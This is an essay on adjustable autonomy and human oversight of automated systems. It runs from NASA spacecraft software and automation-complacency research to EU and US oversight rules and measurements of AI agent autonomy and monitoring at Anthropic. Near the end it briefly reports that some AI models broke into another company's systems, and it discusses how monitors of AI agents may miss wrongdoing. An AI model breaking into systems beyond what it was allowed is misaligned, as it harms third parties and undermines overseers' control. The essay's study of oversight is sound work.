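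Deep Space 1's Remote Agent ran on top of the ordinary flight software. As a safeguard, ground controllers could also send immediate commands to that software. The 1981 Air Force goals had required a separate route of this kind.

That route helps only if engineers have time to use it. The probe was cruising, so it could wait while engineers on Earth studied the problem. If the executive had stopped while the imaginary probe was braking at Saturn, they could have lost the mission even with full access to the flight software. For manoeuvres like that, the spacecraft also needs a simple onboard backup.

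### Who should be able to change the level?

The definition by Dorais and colleagues allows a person, another system or the machine itself to change the level, but individual projects were stricter. Ten years later, some of the same engineers at Johnson built software in which only people could change it. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, started from the written procedures that astronauts and flight controllers already followed. For each step, a person could choose one of three levels:

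- **manual:** a person does it;
- **consent:** the software does it after a person approves;
- **automated:** the software does it as soon as the conditions are right.

People set the autonomy levels before a procedure began, but procedure writers could mark a step as always manual, for example because it needed human judgement or because no sensor showed whether it had worked. If a person refused consent, the software exited the procedure.

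The approach let NASA introduce automation gradually. Each procedure contained both manual and automatic versions of its steps, so engineers could approve both at once and operators could switch between them without a costly new certification. Responsibility was also fairly clear, because a person had chosen in advance who or what would do each step.

Schreckenghost and colleagues tried the software on a detailed simulation of the International Space Station's power system in which a switch had tripped unexpectedly. They ran the procedure once with all 16 steps manual and once with eight automated, and both runs worked. The partly automated run seemed faster, mainly because nobody had to search through screens for the right reading, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. They also wrote 16 procedures for supervising a humanoid robot called Centaur and had tried five of them by the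 time they published.

The main weakness of leaving the choice to people is that someone has to be available and notice that the level is wrong. If a step is set to require operator consent and the operator is out of contact, the work stops. If it is set to automated and conditions change in a way the procedure doesn't check for, the software continues.

Some systems let either the person or the machine start a change in the level of autonomy. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted their robot arm to stop and ask for help when it met an unusual situation, while the user could take over at any time. Terry Fong's group let either the robot or the person start the change, depending on which one needed help. People can then ignore routine work and still deal with the hard cases, but they receive those cases at short notice, perhaps after an hour of thinking about something else. Kortenkamp and colleagues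 had the robot wait safely until the person was ready. This is sensible for a robot arm holding a battery, but a probe about to fly past Saturn can't stop and wait for help.

In the most permissive arrangement, the machine changes its own level of autonomy without human approval. Schreckenghost and colleagues cite research in which programs used Markov models, which give the probability of moving from one situation to another, to work out when to transfer control. Such a program can estimate whether waiting for a person is likely to do more harm than acting. It can also respond during a loss of radio contact, when nobody could approve the change.

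A machine can change its own autonomy level by lowering it and handing control to a person, or by raising it and overriding a person. Handing over is usually safe if somebody is ready to take control. Overriding is more dangerous because the machine may be acting on a faulty sensor or an incomplete model, and the person may be trying to correct that error. There are still good reasons to override in a few cases. Dorais and colleagues wanted a rover to stop an operator from accidentally turning it over, or from draining its batteries until it lost contact, which the operator couldn't undo.

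In the life-support test, however, the software did not override manual commands. The people there could investigate warnings in person and sometimes wanted to experiment with new tactics, so there was much less need for the software to override them. A rover's operator sees only what the rover's cameras and sensors send, and may not notice a steep slope. Letting a machine raise its own authority is most justified when harm would be quick and permanent and the operator is unlikely to see it coming. Even then, people should set the limits beforehand and keep a way to disable them, because if a rover's tilt sensor is faulty, its software might block every command that would move it to safety.

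### Who approved what in 2025?

In July 2025, JPL tested software on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. The software looked ahead along the satellite's path, detected clouds and determined whether to take a picture. There was too little time to get approval from the ground for each picture, so people had approved the rule beforehand. A mistake would usually have resulted in no more than a wasted or missed picture.

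JPL kept people more closely involved when it used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars that December. The model chose the points along the route, a job that human planners normally do. Engineers reviewed the route, made small changes and tested the commands on a simulated rover before sending them. Perseverance then drove more than 400 metres over the two days. The arrangement was close to planning on the ground for the Remote Agent, in which software wrote the plan, people checked it, and the spacecraft carried it out.

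## Did choosing a level of autonomy help the people in charge?

Marshall's test bed, 3T and the Remote Agent all gave people ways to take back some control. This is useful only if they know what is going on and can still do the job. Psychologists who studied factories and cockpits had good reasons to doubt both, because someone who only watches an automatic process tends to lose track of it and then takes over badly when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

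### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem, mainly for industrial plants. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them. But they left the operators with every task they could not work out how to automate, and often gave little thought to helping with those tasks.

One such task was taking over by hand. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new value with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated system may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. If their corrections are clumsy, they may not be able to tell whether the plant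 is behaving oddly because of the original fault or because of what they did.

Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to control plants by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience.

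Operators also need to know the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm cannot do this, so they make their first decisions with very little information.

By this reasoning, Marshall's intermediate modes should have helped somewhat, because an operator who takes over a single switch needs to understand only a small part of the power system and gets some practice at working it by hand. But that practice would not prepare anyone to run the whole system if all the programs failed together.

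An operator whose only job is to raise the alarm has to watch a display on which very little happens, and Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot do this for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping. An automatic alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

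Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose one of a spacecraft's three batteries is failing and the controller draws more power from the other two. The voltage stays normal, so the operator sees nothing wrong until those two can no longer cover the shortfall. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor what they controlled for unusual changes.

She also pointed out that a person cannot check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. She called supervising the computer an "impossible task" if engineers had installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job.

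Her remedies depended mostly on how much time there was:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically.
- If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide that, and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the process.
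- In between, operators can gain time with responses that they have practised until they are second nature.

Bainbridge suggested that operators spend part of each shift controlling the process by hand or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than particular responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

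She used "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. More than forty years later, *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applied the idea to the way engineers in her own field, human factors, rely on training, procedures, design and more automation.

### Should the machine ask first?

In the early 1990s, researchers working on airliners distinguished between two ways of supervising an automatic system. Under management by consent, the system waits for a person's approval before taking an important action, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless the person intervenes. The boundary between the two falls between steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

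Aircraft makers had made different choices. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until a pilot acted to allow it, which is management by consent. On the MD-11, Douglas automated most responses to faults in systems such as hydraulics and electrical power. The aircraft changed its own settings and then alerted the pilots, which is closer to management by exception.

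Requiring consent keeps people aware of what the machine is about to do and lets them object first. But approval can become a habit, and an operator who has approved 200 sensible requests may not read the next one carefully. Careful checking also takes effort. Bainbridge described an experiment in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and now had to check the computer's as well. She concluded that if people must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

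Management by exception saves this effort but relies on people to notice when they need to step in. One plan for air traffic control would have let aircraft choose more of their own routes, with controllers intervening only when necessary. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers tried out the rules on imagined incidents. The controllers found early intervention hard to justify because it would slow traffic, and hard to carry out because it added to their work. Waiting was just as difficult, presumably because it left them less time and fewer safe options.

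A spacecraft's power system can act without consent in some situations and wait for it in others. It must disconnect a short circuit immediately, but it can usually wait for consent before stopping a week-long experiment.

Operators have to remember which level of autonomy is active, and they can be wrong more often when a system offers more levels. An automatic descent mode may have contributed to the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 while it was landing at Bangalore. The pilot flying seems to have realised too late that both flight directors, the displays that guide the pilots' steering, needed to be in another mode, although the aircraft showed the active mode in text.

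### What experiments found

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people stop checking automation that seems to be working. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

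For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same, either high or low. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed. But when people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very well, whether or not the reliability varied.

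The second result suggests that people miss failures partly because they have other work to do. This matters for spacecraft because NASA hoped to use automation to give each operator more to look after. The participants monitored well when monitoring was all they did, but this need not conflict with Bainbridge's claim about the limits of attention. Their sessions lasted only half an hour, which is about as long as she thought people could manage and much shorter than a control room shift.

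The experiments show that people's attention drifts away from an automatic system whose reliability is constant. But the division of work between person and machine stayed the same throughout each task, so the experiments could not show which level of autonomy would prevent this. Varying the reliability seems to have kept people alert, but engineers would not deliberately make a spacecraft's fault detection less reliable in alternate ten-minute periods. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a system if engineers added artificial failures.

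More practice may not help much either. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, both novices and experts become complacent, and simple practice does not cure it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a computer did not flag it, or do the wrong thing because the computer recommended it. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. So a second controller is less of a safeguard than it might seem if both rely on the same program. Bainbridge's hours of manual practice may still be worthwhile because they preserve the skill to take over, even if they don't help controllers notice when they need to.

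Changing the level of automation from time to time might keep people involved. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes this idea, called adaptive automation, as a proposed way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. It resembles the adjustable autonomy of NASA's later software, but NASA's engineers mostly wanted the level to suit the situation, whereas adaptive automation might give a person some work simply so that they don't lose track of what the system is doing.

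Evidence is mixed on whether a higher level of automation has to make people worse at handling failures. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and found that more automation helped people while everything worked but hurt their performance when the automation failed. In 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in a nuclear control room and did not find it.

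The two results may differ because the people and the work were different. Someone in a laboratory often learns a simple task in an hour or two, with one screen and one automatic aid. If the aid takes over the main task, the person may have little left to do that keeps them informed. A nuclear crew has years of training, several sources of information about the same equipment, and colleagues who talk to each other. When one procedure is automated, the crew still has plenty to do and may follow the plant's condition through that other work. A trade-off may also exist in control rooms but be too small to detect among the other things that affect a crew's performance. Studies of experienced crews tend to be small because such crews are hard to recruit.

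Spacecraft flight controllers resemble a nuclear crew more than laboratory participants. An astronaut who tends the power system for a few minutes between experiments is arguably closer to the people in the 1993 study, who had other tasks to do at the same time.

### Why one grade was too coarse

Researchers who compare levels of autonomy have to decide what the level applies to. A computer that collects all the data but leaves every decision to a person affects that person differently from one that makes every decision using data the person has collected. For this reason, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) graded the automation of four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

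In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski turned a similar idea into a design tool at NASA's Johnson Space Center. They were building SMART (Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Re-planning Tool), a prototype program to manage the flight of a future crewed vehicle. They found many ways to test how intelligent a finished system was, but no standard method for deciding how autonomous it should be.

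The scale has eight levels for each of four functions: observe, orient, decide and act. The names come from the military thinker John Boyd's description of human decision-making. At levels 1 and 2 the person does most of the work, and at levels 3 to 5 the person and the computer share it. At levels 6 to 8 the computer works independently, and the person sees less information and has less power to override it as the level rises.

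The following example is invented, but the levels are those of Proud and colleagues. A spacecraft's battery is getting too hot while it charges.

| Function | Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 6 | Collects the readings and puts the battery's temperature at the top of the list | Reads the list |
| Orient | 4 | Predicts that the battery will pass its safe limit in 40 minutes | Works out whether the charger or the temperature sensor is faulty |
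| Decide | 3 | Ranks the options: charge more slowly, stop charging or disconnect the battery | Ranks them too, and has the final say |
| Act | 3 | Stops the charging after the person approves | Approves |

The average level is 4. Suppose another spacecraft has levels of 3, 3, 4 and 6, which also average 4. Its computer displays every reading unsorted, so a person has to spot the hot battery. The computer does most of the analysis, and its ranking of the options counts for more than the person's. It then stops the charging by itself and tells the person it has done so, and the person can reverse the decision.

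A single grade would treat these designs as equal, even though they handle faults differently. If the temperature sensor is faulty and the battery is fine, the first design gives a person the chance to find out before charging stops. If nobody is looking at the screen, though, it may let the battery overheat. Neither design would protect the battery if nobody spotted the reading, but the second can act without waiting for approval once the fault is recognised. The average is also doubtful, because Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 for one function does not involve the same costs or training as a 5 for another.

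The functions also depend on one another. If the first spacecraft's observe function rose from level 6 to level 8, the computer would stop showing the person any readings. The person would still have to approve the action but would have no way to judge it. A system can therefore nominally use management by consent while the person approves whatever the computer recommends.

### How much should people trust it?

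To choose the levels, Proud and colleagues wrote questionnaires that produced two limits for each function, the highest level that people would trust and the highest that was worth the cost. Designers would use the lower of the two. If a function was worth building at level 6 but people would trust it only at level 4, the designers would build it at level 4, or run tests and train the users until the trust limit rose.

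The questions about trust included how well a person could understand the function and whether they could produce a better answer themselves. In one example, an engine is about to shut down during launch, and the computer recommends Morón in Spain for an emergency landing. A person realises that the engine will run for another 20 seconds and that the secondary engines will then ignite, which makes Zaragoza the better choice. When the engine stops 20 seconds later, the computer changes its recommendation to Zaragoza. A function is poorly suited to a high level of autonomy if its users have to guess what the computer will recommend next.

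Familiarity mattered too. Flight controllers were used to basing launch-abort decisions on the vehicle's speed. One program replaced speed with a single score for each landing site, which controllers had to compare with 1, and its users never came to trust it.

When the team tried the tool, functions used during launch generally scored as more autonomous than the rest, because there is so little time. Deciding scored as the least autonomous function in every phase of flight. Proud and colleagues explained that people had always made most of the decisions at NASA, so automating them required the greatest increase in trust. This suggests that the tool partly measured what NASA was used to, and the low scores do not show that people make those decisions better than a computer would. The team had also not yet calibrated the questionnaires, so a result of 5 did not necessarily mean level 5 on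 the scale.

A deeper problem with using trust as a limit is that people can trust a system too much. Proud and colleagues worried mainly about people trusting a good system too little, but people in the 1993 experiments did not check an imperfect system often enough. Training that raises users' trust could make them check even less unless it also teaches them when the system is likely to be wrong.

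The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led a different attempt to improve on a single scale. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), covers the difficulty of the task and the surroundings as well as how little the system depends on people. A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided is as independent of people as one that searches a collapsed building unaided, but the second has a much harder task. Including difficulty makes comparisons between robots fairer, but operators can't learn from the rating which decisions they can still make.

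### The case for abandoning levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving up levels of autonomy altogether. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, was mostly about drones and other unmanned vehicles, and the board wanted the military to use more autonomy. The board had reviewed many studies of levels funded by the Department of Defense and concluded that the studies had done more harm than good.

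Critics mainly objected that autonomy levels describe the computer, while a mission depends on how the computer and people work together. Engineers trying to reach the next level add functions to the computer and may neglect the displays that show operators whether it is doing what the mission requires. When that happens, extra staff have to fill the gaps, and the system handles unexpected events poorly.

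The Board also argued that no vehicle has just one level of autonomy, because each carries out many functions at once, and the ones that need a person change during the mission. A drone might navigate alone on the way to an area but need close supervision once it arrives.

Lastly, the Board thought that a scale of autonomy levels ending in "fully autonomous" encouraged commanders to imagine machines acting without limits. In its view, every autonomous system has human supervisors at some level, and the idea of a fully autonomous machine makes no more sense than the idea of a fully autonomous soldier.

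War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* also says that people who write about levels of autonomy rarely agree on what the levels are.

In place of levels, the Board wanted designers to examine a system in three ways. The first was by the people involved, from the operator of one vehicle up to the commander of the mission. The second was by the phase of the mission. The third was by five trade-offs that can cause trouble if nobody considers them early on:

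| What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The best performance in expected situations against the ability to adapt | The system breaks down when surprised |
| Following a plan efficiently against checking whether it still makes sense | People get locked into the wrong plan |
| Central control against control spread among several units | Coordination becomes expensive |
| The local view against the overall view | People have too much data and decide slowly |
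| Short-term goals against long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

One of the Board's examples was surveillance drones. The military had expected to keep 20 continuous patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85. It was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. This is good evidence that an unmanned aircraft can need many people, which you couldn't tell from its level of autonomy. But it isn't evidence that levels caused the problem, since commanders would probably have wanted more patrols whatever level engineers had given the aircraft.

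The framework had some influence inside the Department. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the Department's group on autonomy research, still presented it three years later.

### What can still be said for levels?

The Board accepted part of the case for levels. It described Sheridan's scale as a vocabulary for how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, but objected that others had turned this vocabulary into a plan for developing vehicles. Sheridan had never meant his levels as stages to advance through, so he and the Board largely agreed on this point.

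The Board's strongest objections also apply much less to levels set separately for each function. Proud and colleagues had already allowed one vehicle to have several levels at once, and their results differed between launch and orbit. The Board wanted designers to state openly which tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, and a phrase like "act, level 3" is a short way to do that.

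Buyers have another reason to want some kind of measure. Husar and Stracener, in *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions*, accepted the Board's criticism in 2014 but pointed out that engineers still have to compare designs before anyone builds them. They proposed to treat a system's autonomy as an arrow on a graph, with human interaction (HI) on one axis and machine automation (MA) on the other. The length of the arrow shows whether the person and machine together can do the mission. If the required length is 1, the acceptable designs lie on an arc:

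MA² + HI² = 1

A design with 0.8 of machine automation would then need 0.6 of human interaction, and one with 0.96 would need only 0.28. The measurement therefore includes human work again, and the graph shows that this work can differ greatly between two equally capable systems.

The formula treats the two contributions as separately adjustable, but the experiments on complacency suggest that they aren't. When a machine takes over more of the work, the person may pay less attention to it, so the 0.28 on the graph may not be available when the machine fails. The graph also returns to a single grade for the whole vehicle, so it would not distinguish a person who spends an hour approving decisions from one who spends an hour copying down temperatures.

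For the hot battery, choosing "act, level 3" means that charging will not stop without approval. The engineers still have to find out whether the person who gives approval will be awake, know how the battery normally behaves, and be able to answer within 40 minutes.

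## Which later questions of human oversight had these systems already met?

European Union law will soon require that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, and US military policy already requires something similar for weapons. Both address problems that engineers at NASA and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had faced when they let people direct machines that could mostly run on their own.

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026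 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. No regulator has had to enforce the article yet, so it is unclear how strictly it will apply.

In 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which binds the department itself, and in 2023 it replaced the directive with a new version. The directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary, since an operator has no time to approve each shot when a ship's gun is firing at incoming missiles.

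### Taking part of the control

On Marshall's test bed, an operator could take control of one switch while the programs ran the rest. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Because of the first "or", a supplier could arguably comply with a stop button alone. The overseer would then have roughly the same choice as the test bed's users had before the intermediate modes, which was to control the whole system or none of it.

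The overseer must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. This gives partial control over a system that makes separate decisions, since a recruiter can ignore one ranking and use the others. It gives less control over a continuous process, because each action has already changed the conditions for the next.

A stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A power system must still supply some equipment after a stop, because switching everything off would also stop the ventilation. Spacecraft engineers had to define safe mode partly by what keeps running, and anyone who designs a stop button for an AI system that runs equipment will have to do the same.

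The Directive's approach is closer to the test bed's. It requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions", so an operator should be able to turn off a function without having to turn off the weapon.

### Knowing what an intervention will do

Before an operator took control of a switch, the planning program Kant showed what this would interrupt. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The Directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status. Neither requires a forecast of what an operator's own intervention would disrupt, so someone who understands a system well may still not know which other work will fail if she stops one part of it.

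Such forecasts are much easier to make for a power system. Kant had the schedule, the priorities and a complete list of switches. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions such as running code or sending messages, may work with websites and files that nobody has listed. Its developers could at least tell the user which actions are reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. On a space station, releasing a seized switch would restore power to a furnace but wouldn't repair a crystal damaged by the outage.

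### Refusing a person's request

Kant could refuse a request whose priority was too low. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a human overseer must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system or its output. According to the Act's introductory text, a system should also respond to its human operator and have limits that it cannot override. A planner like Kant for a city's power grid might fall under these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the electricity supply. Its refusals would fit the rules badly, though there may be some room for argument, because overseers need these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

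In one case, the Act limits what a single overseer can do. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a street camera, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This protects the person in the picture, much as Kant's refusals protected scientists who were not at the controls, though under the Act a second person can refuse, rather than a program.

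The Directive requires some weapons to complete an attack within limits of time and place that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further instructions. This requirement restrains the machine, whereas Kant enforced its priorities against the person asking for a switch.

### Commands and records when something fails

The 1981 Air Force goals required that faults not block executive control from the ground. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require the stop button to work when the rest of the system is faulty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backups as one way to achieve this, but a backup can keep the service running without giving operators a separate route for commands.

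The Directive is more explicit, defining an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. This is close to executive control, but the definition covers only one class of the weapons the Directive permits.

The two military documents differ on what should happen when contact is lost. A Level 5 satellite was to keep working for up to six months. Under the Directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose and attack new targets if its communications fail, and may attack only those that an authorised operator has already selected. The documents offer no general rule for lost contact, because the right response depends on whether stopping or continuing would do more harm.

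For AI agents, a stop route separate from the agent also matters when the software is working but doing something nobody wanted. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had broken into another company's systems. A stop command that the agent has to carry out would be a poor safeguard in such a case.

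The 1981 goals also required an audit trail covering up to six months, which Marshall needed because a satellite might be out of contact for that long. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both suppliers and the organisations using them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These logs instead help people investigate harm and check that a system is working properly. The Directive is less specific about logs. It requires weapons that use AI to follow the Department's principle of traceability, which is mainly about auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

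### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, distinguished by what the user does. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user can be a person or another agent.

They illustrate each level with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page when asked. At L2, they divide the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks. At L3, the agent does most of the work but consults the user about which topics to explore. At L4, it asks the user only when it is stuck, for example at a login page, or needs approval for something important. At L5, it delivers the finished report, and the user can only read its activity log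 or shut it down.

| Level and user's role | Control the user must have | Nearest mode on the test bed | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Plans the work, and calls on the agent or approves its actions | Seizing one switch | The programs ran all the other switches without being asked |
| L2, collaborator | Can take over work and hand it back | Seizing a group of switches | Kant could refuse the takeover |
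| L3, consultant | Can give detailed feedback | Changing the schedule | The operator edited the schedule directly, without waiting to be consulted |
| L4, approver | Approves important actions, and can specify which ones need approval | Monitoring, when the computers asked for help | The computers could shed loads without approval |
| L5, observer | Has an emergency off-switch | Monitoring | The operator could leave this mode at any time |

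The test bed best matches L2 because it let control pass in both directions and let both sides see the progress of the work, as that level requires. Its first version was closer to L5, except that the user could take over the whole system and run it by hand.

Most of the mismatches arise because Feng and colleagues treat a level as a developer's decision about an agent, whereas Marshall's operators chose a mode for particular switches at a particular time. Someone testing a pump by hand was an operator for the pump's switch and an observer for nearly everything else, so no single level describes that person's role. A single grade did not describe DSCS III for much the same reason.

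Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, roughly how much an agent is able to do. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with dozens of tools that regularly asks for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. A remote power controller on the test bed was like the calculator program because it operated without approval but could do little except open and close a circuit.

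The names of Feng and colleagues' levels can mislead readers who know an earlier AI scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that gives advice when a person asks for it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user, while the agent does most of the work.

One later proposal is for an independent body to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent with evidence of its behavior, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would cover only that agent in that setting, so a developer who added a database-editing tool might have to apply again. For the test bed, a certificate would have to state the level of its most automatic mode, which would give a buyer no information about seizing switches.

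Testers would measure the level by first running an agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as L5. Otherwise they would allow approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeded. This method is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose a developer designs an agent to consult its user but to carry on if nobody answers. A capable version might pass alone and count as L5, while a weaker version of the same design would need help and receive a lower level.

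Feng and colleagues leave open several questions that would have been familiar at Marshall. They ask how an agent should respond when a user requests a takeover, and how it should handle a change that sets off a cascade of others. Kant's forecasts were an answer to both. Feng and colleagues also ask what should happen after someone uses the emergency off-switch, and for spacecraft the usual answer was safe mode.

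### Measuring autonomy in use

Pivirotto's team graded a satellite from its design documents. AI companies can measure what their agents do at work and how people supervise them, because the agents run on the companies' own computers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and with software that customers had built on its models.

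The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these turns lasted about 45 seconds or less. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025, and at least 45 minutes by early January. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also giving the agent more ambitious work. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can seem less autonomous because it finishes sooner.

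The study also measured how much authority users gave the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. As users gained experience, they moved from management by consent towards management by exception.

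Anthropic concluded that experienced users were still supervising the agent, and advised governments against requiring people to approve every action. The company has an interest in this advice, since such a rule would make its product slower to use. Article 14 contains no such general rule. Anthropic's figures show that people change how they supervise, but not that they supervise well. The researchers in the 1993 flight experiments could count the malfunctions that people missed, whereas Anthropic counted interruptions and has no comparable count of mistakes that nobody interrupted. It also acknowledged that experienced users might interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

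Claude Code also stopped itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops), while 11 per cent of its stops were to request approval. Kortenkamp's robot arm had also stopped to ask for help. It is not known whether Claude Code stops at the right moments.

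The researchers sampled 998,481 individual actions from customers' software. About 80 per cent came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements and, when checked, sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the real figures for oversight are probably lower. The researchers could not always tell a real action from a test, or see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

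In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, part of which estimates how much of the company's own AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the method, which applies a scale from the research group Epoch AI to internal messages and documents. AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 no person is involved.

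Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, but none of the work measured was at AL5. The scale mostly measures who does the work, so work at AL4 could have a supervisor who reads every line or one who glances at the result.

Anthropic separately reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform, with a monitoring program checking each action before it happened. In August that program blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second program reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the flagged records were one or two in every thousand. If both figures are right, the second program read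 50 to 100 million records a week, and people saw about one in every one to two million.

An audit trail on that scale is useful only if the programs reading it choose the right 50 cases. The low blocking rate doesn't show whether they do, because it could mean either that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor rarely noticed. Even ordinary supervision is hard to keep up with. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

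### Who checks the figures?

Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks. Staff surveys have problems too. In May 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The absence of AL5 work is reassuring, but it should be treated with the same caution.

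Outside evaluators can help if they have enough access and can publish what they find. METR later spent several months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and the AI could not yet make the most important contributions by itself.

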